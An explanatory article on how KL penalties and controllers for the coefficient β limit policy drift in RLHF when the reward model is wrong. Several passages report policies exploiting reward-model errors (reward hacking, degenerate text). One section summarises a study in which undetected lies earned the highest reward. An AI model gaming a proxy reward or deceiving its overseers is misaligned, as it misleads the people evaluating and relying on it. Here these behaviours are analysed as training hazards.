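# KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how far they limit policy drift when the reward model is wrong

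## The KL penalty, policy drift and reward-model error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for things people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the quality of a summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, divides the work into three stages. First, labellers write example answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score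 higher. InstructGPT's third stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so anything the model learned about quality in that stage came through the reward model.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the thing it should measure is the true reward. The reward-model error for a given prompt and response is the proxy reward minus the true reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that errors should be expected when the reward model learns from samples of the starting model and training then produces a very different model, because the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

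### The objective

In the language of reinforcement learning, the model under training is a policy, π: for each prompt x it gives a probability to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, with r for the proxy reward:

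$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL term measures policy drift, and the KL coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of drift, in units of reward. At β = 0.5, a change that adds one nat of drift improves the objective only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than half a point.

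Limiting reward-model error is only one reason for the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even when the reward model is perfect. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep their continuations coherent and on topic, because they had asked their labellers to judge only style. So a penalty can keep text fluent and varied while doing little about reward-model error.

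### KL divergence in nats

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Drift is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In an illustrative example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the two policies were identical, the drift would be zero.

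Swapping the two policies in the formula gives a different value, 0.51 nats, so KL is not strictly a distance. RLHF uses the order that averages over the trained policy's responses. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the penalty is therefore large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference assigned a probability of 0.01 has drifted ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Abandoning a response incurs a much smaller penalty. If the policy in the example stopped producing B altogether, its drift would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

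The formula doesn't account for what the responses mean. Moving probability from B to A changes the penalty by the same amount whether A is the better answer or a harmful one that the reward model scores too highly.

A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to carry out the sum, so trainers estimate it from samples.

### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix one prompt. Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the quantity to maximise becomes

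$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

The objective for this prompt is then β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised.

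In the two-response example, suppose the proxy reward is 1.1 for A and 0 for B, with β = 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of A by exp(2.2), about 9, which gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 used above. This policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.99 and a KL penalty of 0.18, for a net of 0.81. The reference policy would net 0.55. Going further and always answering A would lower the net to 0.75, because the penalty would rise by more than the reward.

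Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Under that interpretation, a wrong reward is wrong evidence, and β sets how much weight it gets. The formula also does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for human-preference rewards and for rewards from an automatic correctness check.

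The derivation assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution and that the optimiser finds the maximum. A neural network trained for a limited time may do neither. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task with a known reward, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. After two million training episodes, their 124-million-parameter policies were still well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves towards, and a run that stops early may have drifted less than its β would eventually allow.

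### Which errors move the policy

Suppose the reward model overrates every response to some prompt by the same amount, c. The numerator of π* gains a factor of exp(c/β) for every response, and so does Z(x), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The reward model could not have learned that constant, because its training loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt.

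In practice, a constant added to the reward model's scores no longer cancels if some responses receive a fixed reward instead. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place, whatever the reward model's score. Adding a constant to the learned scores leaves those rewards at −1, which changes the difference between them and all the others. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, which fixes the constant.

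Errors that vary between responses do not cancel. Write the proxy reward as true reward plus error, r = r_true + e. The exponential splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\exp\!\big(e(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the KL penalty, reward-model error shifts the optimal policy in exactly the same way as true reward. If the reward model overrates one response by one point relative to another, the optimum multiplies the odds between them by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If A and B in the two-response example were equally good and the whole 1.1-point gap were due to error, the policy would still drift 0.37 nats towards A, with no gain in true reward.

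### A Gaussian example

Two responses are too few to show how drift grows as β falls, so the hypothetical calculation below uses a normal distribution of rewards, which is nearly as simple. It assumes that, for a given prompt, the proxy reward of responses drawn from the reference policy is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that training reaches the optimum.

Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) and completing the square in the exponent gives another normal density, with the same standard deviation and with mean μ + σ²/β. The expected proxy reward therefore rises by σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so the drift is σ²/(2β²) nats. (The optimum reweights responses only according to their reward, so the drift over responses equals the drift over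 rewards.)

| Standard deviation σ | KL coefficient β | Gain in mean proxy reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 and the drift is 2 nats. Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the drift. Eliminating β from the two formulas gives a gain of σ√(2 KL), so each additional nat of drift adds less reward than the one before.

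The result depends more heavily on the assumption of normally distributed scores as β falls. At a gain of 4 standard deviations, the reference policy would match or beat the trained policy's typical response in about three of every 100,000 samples, and a learned reward model's scores can't safely be assumed to stay normal that far into the tail.

### Penalty and constraint

A KL penalty discourages drift without fixing how much occurs, whereas a constraint limits the amount directly by maximising the expected proxy reward subject to KL ≤ K, for some budget K. The solution of the constrained problem has the same exponential form as that of the penalised one, with β as the Lagrange multiplier. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) works through the algebra for a different problem, robustness to an uncertain environment, and finds that the best multiplier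 is the one at which the divergence exactly equals the budget. Every β thus corresponds to some budget, and every budget small enough to bind corresponds to some β.

But the β that corresponds to a given KL budget depends on the rewards. In the Gaussian example, a budget of K nats corresponds to β = σ/√(2K), so a budget of 2 nats corresponds to β = 0.5 if σ is 1 and β = 1 if σ is 2. If β stays at 0.5 while the spread of the reward model's scores, σ, doubles from 1 to 2, drift rises from 2 nats to 8. Researchers in robot control and games met this problem before it came up for language models. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) replaces a KL penalty with a hard limit because reward and KL are on an arbitrary relative scale, and *SPO* (2024) does the same on the grounds that a KL limit is less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

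With a fixed β, a noisier reward model leads to more drift, when one would want less. Suppose the true reward has standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error that also has standard deviation 1. The variance of the proxy reward is then 2. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4, half of it true reward and half error, and the drift is 4 nats. An error-free reward model would have given the same gain of 2 in true reward with only 2 nats of drift. A budget of 2 nats prevents the extra drift, but the gain in true reward falls to about 1.4.

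Neither arrangement in this example makes the true reward fall below its starting level. Independent, normally distributed error wastes some of the policy's drift but never causes over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward declines.

A limit on average drift also only loosely constrains the drift on any single prompt. The same multiplier applies to every prompt, so most of the drift occurs on prompts with widely spread scores. If σ = 1 for half the prompts and σ = 3 for the other half, an average drift of 2 nats means 0.4 nats on the first half and 3.6 on the second. When the wide spread comes from reward-model error, the policy drifts most on the prompts where drift is least useful.

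### Drift from the reference and the size of a step

Reinforcement-learning papers also use KL divergence to limit how far each update moves the policy, often with the same symbol β. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that both Ziegler's group and the InstructGPT team used. One variant of PPO penalises the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update, and doubles or halves β to keep that divergence near a target. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same doubling and halving in a newer algorithm. The hard limits in the 2018 and 2024 papers above also apply to the change from the previous iteration's policy, so they do not bound drift from a fixed reference. Those papers' point about reward scale also applies to RLHF.

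A limit on each update bounds how fast the policy drifts, but small updates in a constant direction add up quickly. In the Gaussian example, 20 updates of 0.01 nats each, all raising the mean reward, produce a drift of 4 nats from the start, because KL grows with the square of the shift in the mean. After 100 such updates, the drift is 100 nats. RLHF with PPO normally restricts each update through the algorithm and penalises drift from the reference policy through the reward. Only the reference penalty pulls the policy back towards the distribution on which the reward model was trained. This distinction has become more important because some recent training recipes, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, have dropped the reference penalty and control only the drift from the policy that generated the training samples.

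Trainers who keep the reference penalty can set it in three ways. With a fixed coefficient, they choose β once and accept whatever drift results. With a target KL, they choose the amount of drift, and a controller raises β when the measured KL is too high and lowers it when it is too low. With an error-dependent penalty, they increase β, or deduct more from the reward itself, as the estimated reward-model error grows, so that the policy gains less from scores that look unreliable. One such estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained reward models.

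## The 2019 controller that steers towards a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller, which several RLHF libraries later copied, to make experiments comparable. They found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts. When two runs drift by different amounts and one earns more reward, it is hard to tell whether its training method was better or its policy just moved further. In some of their experiments, they therefore fixed the amount of drift and let β vary.

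In the Gaussian example, each β gives exactly one amount of drift when the reward is normalised, as it was here, so the example would not have predicted the problem. This holds only if rewards are normally distributed and training reaches the optimum. Two reward models with the same variance can score rare responses differently, and two runs with the same number of samples can stop at different distances from the optimum. Either difference could explain the spread between seeds.

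### Tasks and targets

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the two style tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it for 24 more. Labellers compared four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one in the sentiment task and the most vividly descriptive one in the descriptive task. The target KL was 10 nats for the sentiment task, 6 for the descriptive task, and 8 for the smaller test with the sentiment classifier.

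These figures measure drift over the whole continuation, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. That total is still a large change, because a typical continuation from the trained policy is then about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

Ziegler's group chose the target KL by judgement. They found that policies that drifted further earned more reward but wrote less natural text. With no penalty, the continuations became strings of cheerful fragments such as "easily easily easily!" With the chosen targets and a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original in 88% of sentiment contexts and 86% of descriptive ones.

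The same group used a fixed β for summarisation, with 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The paper does not compare a fixed β with the controller on the same task.

A KL penalty does not measure the quality of the reward, as an accident in the project shows. A bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and training produced a model that wrote negative but natural text. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The controller adjusts β using only the measured KL, so a policy can stay at the target while its outputs get worse.

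### The update rule

After each measurement of KL, the controller computes a relative error and adjusts β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The error is the measured KL minus the target KL, divided by the target and clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A measured KL of 12 raises β by 2%, and so does one of 50, because clipping limits how much a single extreme measurement can change β.

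The controller can change β only slowly. β grows by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least ln 2 / ln 1.02, or about 35 updates, and a tenfold increase takes about 116. Assuming one controller update per batch and the style tasks' batch size of 1,024, a doubling uses about 36,000 of the run's two million samples. A full run has about 1,950 batches, enough for more than 50 doublings, so in practice the rule limits how quickly β changes but not how large or small it can become.

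Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller in log space, because each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error. Adding up the changes gives

$$\log\beta_t\;\approx\;\log\beta_0+0.1\,(e_0+e_1+\dots+e_{t-1})$$

so the level of β depends on the sum of all past errors. Control engineers call this integral control. It has a real advantage: β keeps changing until the error is zero, so if the system settles at all, it settles on the target. It also has a well-known tendency to overshoot.

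### Library versions

Later code replaces the constant 0.1 with a ratio. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, the update is

$$\beta\;\leftarrow\;\beta\left(1+e\,\frac{n}{H}\right)$$

where e is the same clipped error, n is the amount of training since the last update, and H is a constant called the horizon. If n counts samples, the speed no longer depends on the batch size: at the maximum rate, β doubles after about 3.5 horizons' worth of samples, whether they arrive in large batches or small ones. Ziegler's constant of 0.1 at a batch size of 1,024 is equivalent to a horizon of 10,240 samples.

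The units of n are easy to get wrong. OpenDILab describes n as the number of training steps taken. If a trainer passed in 1 for each optimiser step but used a horizon of 10,240 meant for samples, β would take about 35,000 updates to double, so it would in effect be fixed. Making n too large is worse. If n reached five times the horizon while drift was well below target, the multiplier would be zero, and β would stay at zero for the rest of the run.

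PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a class in the TorchRL library, takes the same three settings: a starting β, a target and a horizon. Neither it nor OpenDILab's class has default values, so users have to choose all three. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a starting β of 0.1 and a target of 6 to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer Stack Exchange questions.

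TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, had a controller with the same formula. According to the *Trainer* page in an older version of the documentation, TRL's PPO implementation largely followed the structure of Ziegler's paper. Hugging Face later deprecated that PPO trainer and has since deleted the controller.

### PPO's doubling and halving

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, published two years earlier, uses a much coarser rule. It doubles β when the measured KL exceeds 1.5 times the target, halves it when the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This rule can therefore change β as much in one update as Ziegler's controller can in 35.

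PPO can change β in such large steps because its KL starts again from zero at each update, so the next reading depends on the current β and hardly at all on earlier values. When KL is measured from a fixed reference policy, earlier drift carries over. If the policy had drifted too far and needed ten updates to come back, a rule that doubled β at each update would multiply it by 1,024 before the policy returned.

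Even for its original purpose, the adaptive penalty did worse in the 2017 experiments than PPO's other variant, clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. In rare cases the measured KL was also far from the target, but β soon adjusted.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. On five simulated robot-control tasks, the training curves of the two methods were indistinguishable. The coefficient depends on how far the sample's probability has moved and on whether the action was better than expected, not on a KL target. The result concerns the size of each step, so it has no direct bearing on drift from the reference policy.

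### Lag and overshoot

Drift is zero when RLHF starts, so the error is at its lower limit of −0.2. While the error stays there, Ziegler's controller cuts β by 2% at every update. It does this even if the initial β was right, because the rule lowers β whenever drift is below target, whether the penalty is too strong or the policy has not had time to move.

In a hypothetical calculation based on the Gaussian example, the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the target KL is 8 nats. The correct β is then 0.25, and the gain in mean proxy reward is 4. The calculation assumes that β starts at exactly 0.25, that the controller measures KL without error, and that each update moves the mean reward 2% of the way towards the optimum for the current β.

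| Update | β | Gain in mean proxy reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.11 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 74 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| 125 | 0.46 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 155 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

By the time drift reaches the target, β has fallen to less than half its correct value. The controller begins to raise it, but too slowly, and drift peaks at almost twice the target. By update 125 drift is back to about 8 nats, but β has kept rising and is now nearly double its correct value, so drift keeps falling and undershoots the target. The swings get smaller with time. If β had stayed at 0.25, drift would have risen smoothly towards 8 nats and never passed it.

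The size of the swing depends on the assumed 2%. If the policy moves half as fast, the peak rises to almost 18 nats. A real policy doesn't move this regularly, and a trainer who starts with β far from the right value may well be better off with the controller. But the overshoot occurs even without noise or reward model error, because the controller sums past errors and the policy responds slowly.

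The later rows of the table also show the penalty starting to dominate. At β = 0.25 and 8 nats, the KL penalty subtracts 2 points from a reward of 4. At update 125 it subtracts 3.8. The policy can then improve its objective by moving closer to the reference, even at the expense of reward, and the mean proxy reward drops from 5.5 to 3.4 over about 80 updates. Someone watching only the reward curve might think the optimiser had failed.

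### The 2023 ablation

Zhu's group reported a decline of this kind in the paper that proposed Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), a method that trains the policy towards a target distribution with a squared-error loss and a constant KL coefficient. They compared APA with PPO using Ziegler's controller. PPO's performance sometimes deteriorated partway through training, especially in smaller models, and they attributed this to the controller.

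To test the explanation, Zhu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, once with the adaptive penalty and once without KL control. The model trained without KL control reached a higher reward than APA but drifted far more. With the adaptive penalty, which began at β = 0.05, the reward started to fall midway through the run. They attribute the fall to the KL term, which grew to dominate the reward because the policy had moved so far from its starting point.

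That account fits the mechanism in the table, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because it used one small model and one random seed. It also had no PPO run with a constant β, so it can't separate the effect of changing the coefficient from the effect of having a penalty at all. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller. PPO became steadier as models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled KL slightly better than APA did. The result is mainly of historical interest, as an early report that the adaptive penalty could itself lower the reward in models that are tiny by current standards.

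### PID control

Engineers usually correct an integral controller that overshoots by adding proportional and derivative terms. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied this remedy to safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn reward while keeping some measured quantity under a limit. A multiplier sets the weight of the penalty on that quantity, just as β does for drift. The usual method raises the multiplier in proportion to each violation, and Stooke's group pointed out that this is integral control. It oscillates and overshoots, which leads the agent to break the limit during training.

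Applied to KL, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets

$$\beta_t=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,\delta_t+K_I\sum_{s\le t}\delta_s+K_D\,(\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{t-1})\Big),\qquad \delta_t=\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}$$

The proportional term depends on the current error and is zero when the error is zero. The integral term accumulates errors, as Ziegler's rule does. The derivative term depends on how fast KL is changing, so it can raise β while KL is still below the target but rising quickly. In the hypothetical run above, that would have worked against the fall in β during the first 45 updates.

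Stooke and colleagues reported that their method achieved the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and was less sensitive to its settings. They also introduced a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. Dependence on relative scales is also what makes a fixed β hard to choose.

However, an independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier method, even after considerable tuning. On a task called Car Goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID (83 against 64). Both papers study control tasks in which the cost comes from the environment, so neither settles how much PID helps with language models.

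### Two uses in 2026

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied whether using a lie detector when labelling training data leads to more honest language models. They compared models of very different sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in one family. A fixed β produced different amounts of drift at different sizes, which would have made the results harder to compare, so they used PID control to hold KL at 0.15 for every model.

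Hollinsworth's group used a proportional gain of 5, an integral gain of 0.01 and a derivative gain of 50. With these gains, the proportional term alone puts β at 0.25 when the KL reaches 0.20. Ziegler's rule would need about 81 updates to raise β from 0.05 to that value. Because the KL measured on a single batch is noisy, the group smoothed the derivative heavily and let it raise β but never lower it. They also stopped β from falling below 0.05, which prevents the controller from driving it towards zero at the start of training.

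Hollinsworth and colleagues report that KL stayed close to the target without oscillation or overshoot, but the coefficient β was not always as stable. They give its range for five runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different detector setting. In four of them β peaked between 0.25 and 0.47. In the fifth it ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, although its median was only 0.13. The integral gain is too small to explain that peak, so KL had probably jumped briefly to around ten times the target. While β was that high, the penalty must have far outweighed the reward. But a proportional term falls as soon as KL does, whereas Ziegler's rule would have taken more than 200 updates to bring β back from 7.76 to 0.13.

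The group then repeated the main experiments on one model family with a fixed β. Without PID control to hold KL constant, drift varied with model size and was larger when the detector missed more lies, since undetected lies earned the highest rewards. The rates of undetected deception were still very close to those under PID control.

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used PID control for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools, such as zooming in or reading text. Unlike in standard RLHF, the reward combines the correctness of the final answer with bonuses for exploration and for coherent steps. The controller held the average KL per token near 0.15. That comes to 3.6 nats over a 24-token continuation and 19 nats over 128 tokens, so per-token targets are larger than they look next to Ziegler's.

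During this training, the reference was the supervised fine-tuned model. Pixelis also continues to learn while in use, when Zhou keeps the per-token KL between 0.10 and 0.20 relative to a moving average of the policy's recent versions. Since this average follows the policy, the KL range limits only how fast the model changes. Without the safety measures, KL rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed.

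## InstructGPT's fixed coefficient, and later recipes without one

The InstructGPT team kept β at 0.02 for all 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, rather than adjusting it with a controller as Ziegler's group had. According to Lambert, developers later went back to small constant coefficients, and many who train reasoning models use no KL term at all.

### The 2022 sweep

To find a good β, OpenAI's researchers trained models with different values and asked labellers to rate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports poor ratings at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02.

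The reward model's training loss treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other, so a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. At β = 2, one more nat of drift is worthwhile only if it raises the score by at least two points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 88%. At β = 0.02, a gain of 0.02 points is enough, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.5%. The best penalty was therefore very weak, but the ratings were poor without it.

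Scoring the sweep with the reward model would have been much less informative, since the proxy reward is nearly always highest when the policy is unrestrained. But the human ratings don't show why the answers were poor at β = 0. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or its text may have become repetitive, as in Ziegler's runs without a penalty. The researchers also tuned β for only one reward model. In a generalisation test, such models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, not far below the roughly 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. A worse reward model might have needed a different β.

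After RLHF, the team's models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension. The team also tried to use the penalty to fix this. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters, they raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the default, using the original pretrained model as the reference. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning stage worked much better, and the final InstructGPT models had both the mixture and the penalty. The mixture was also in place during the sweep that labellers rated, so even the model with β = 0 had some other restraint.

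### The price of a nat

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", but a fixed β does not limit how far the policy moves. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1, a β of 0.02 allows 1,250 nats of drift and a mean reward 50 standard deviations above its starting point. No real reward model's scores stay normal that far out, and a run of 500 batches, like InstructGPT's, would end long before the policy drifted that far. Drift therefore depends on the shape of the score distribution and the length of training as well as on β.

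The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the objective by that scale, a:

$$a\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=a\left(r-\frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so doubling the reward scale has the same effect as halving β. OpenAI's researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this did not change the scale.

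Overfitting can increase the scale of the rewards. The InstructGPT team's reward model overfitted quickly when they trained it for more than one pass through the data. An overfitted reward model tends to keep widening the gaps between its scores for the responses it was trained to compare. If the gaps between its scores for new responses widen too, the same β permits more drift even though the scores are less reliable.

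Some algorithms also change the reward's scale during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. The original version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt where the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 where it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The division makes the effective KL coefficient β/2 on the first prompt and about β/10 on the second. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) omits the division because it biases training according to prompt difficulty.

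Published coefficients are hard to compare, because how strict each one is also depends on how widely the rewards varied. Ziegler's group used 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, open-instruct, has a constant 0.05. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, starts at 0.005.

### Adding noise to the reward

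A target KL avoids the problem of scale, but it doesn't necessarily work better when the reward model is wrong. The hypothetical figures below extend the earlier Gaussian calculation, which assumes that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed error to a true reward with variance 1 and that training reaches the optimum.

| Scheme | Error variance | β | Drift in nats | Gain in true reward |
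|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β of 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed β of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fixed β of 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Target KL of 2 nats | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Target KL of 2 nats | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Target KL of 2 nats | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Noise in the reward model doesn't reduce the true reward under a fixed β, but under a KL target it reduces it more as the error variance rises. At an error variance of 1, half of the target's 2 nats come from shifting the policy towards responses that the reward model merely overrates, and the other nat raises the true reward by √2, or about 1.41.

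The fixed coefficient therefore does better on true reward alone. Whether it does better overall depends on how the extra drift affects anything the true reward leaves out, such as the model's skill at unrelated tasks.

The constant gain of 2 in the first three rows depends on the reward model's error e being independent of true quality, so that knowing how good a response is doesn't help predict how much the reward model overrates it. The factor exp(e/β) in the optimal policy then reweights responses by their error alone and doesn't change the distribution of true quality. This would hold for other distributions too. The drift figures do depend on normality, which also guarantees that exp(e/β) has a finite average under the reference policy. With heavier tails, a few extremely overrated responses can dominate that average.

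It is generous to assume that the reward model's error is independent of the true reward. Suppose instead that the model overrates bad responses more than good ones, with an error that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with the true reward. At β = 0.5, the policy drifts 5.2 nats and the true reward falls by 0.4. With a target of 2 nats, the true reward falls by only 0.25, but the policy is still worse than it was before training.

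Reward models can also err by understating the differences between responses. A well-calibrated model gives similar scores to responses it cannot distinguish. If its scores capture half of the variance in true reward and add no noise, then β = 0.5 produces a drift of 1 nat and a true gain of 1. A fixed β therefore produces less drift when the scores capture less of that variance, without anyone having to estimate the reward model's error. A controller with a target of 2 nats would lower β to 0.35 and obtain a true gain of 1.41.

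That is the same gain as with the noisy reward model whose error variance is 1. In the Gaussian case, the gain under a target depends only on the correlation between proxy and true reward, which is 0.71 for both models. Under a fixed β, it also depends on how widely the scores are spread. A fixed β therefore works well with a reward model whose scores move closer to the average when they are uncertain, and badly with one whose scores become noisier and more spread out. Training on human comparisons tends to pull uncertain scores towards the average for responses similar to the training data, but there is less reason to expect this as the policy drifts towards unfamiliar responses.

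### Training with β = 0

Many recent recipes have no learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. He shows a run on OLMo 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, with β at zero for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while drift rose at first and then fluctuated, which he considers healthy.

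Recipes for training models to use tools have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 include neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Leaving out the reference policy also avoids running a second model over every sample.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, says in his lecture that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. He gives no figures for either effect.

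The team instead stabilized training by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and sampling 32 responses per prompt, up from 8 in early experiments. They also improved the reliability of the sandboxes that ran the model's commands. To their surprise, reducing noise from the sandboxes could turn a run that collapsed at 300 steps into one that continued smoothly to 1,000. At best, the KL penalty could limit the effects of problems like these without fixing their causes.

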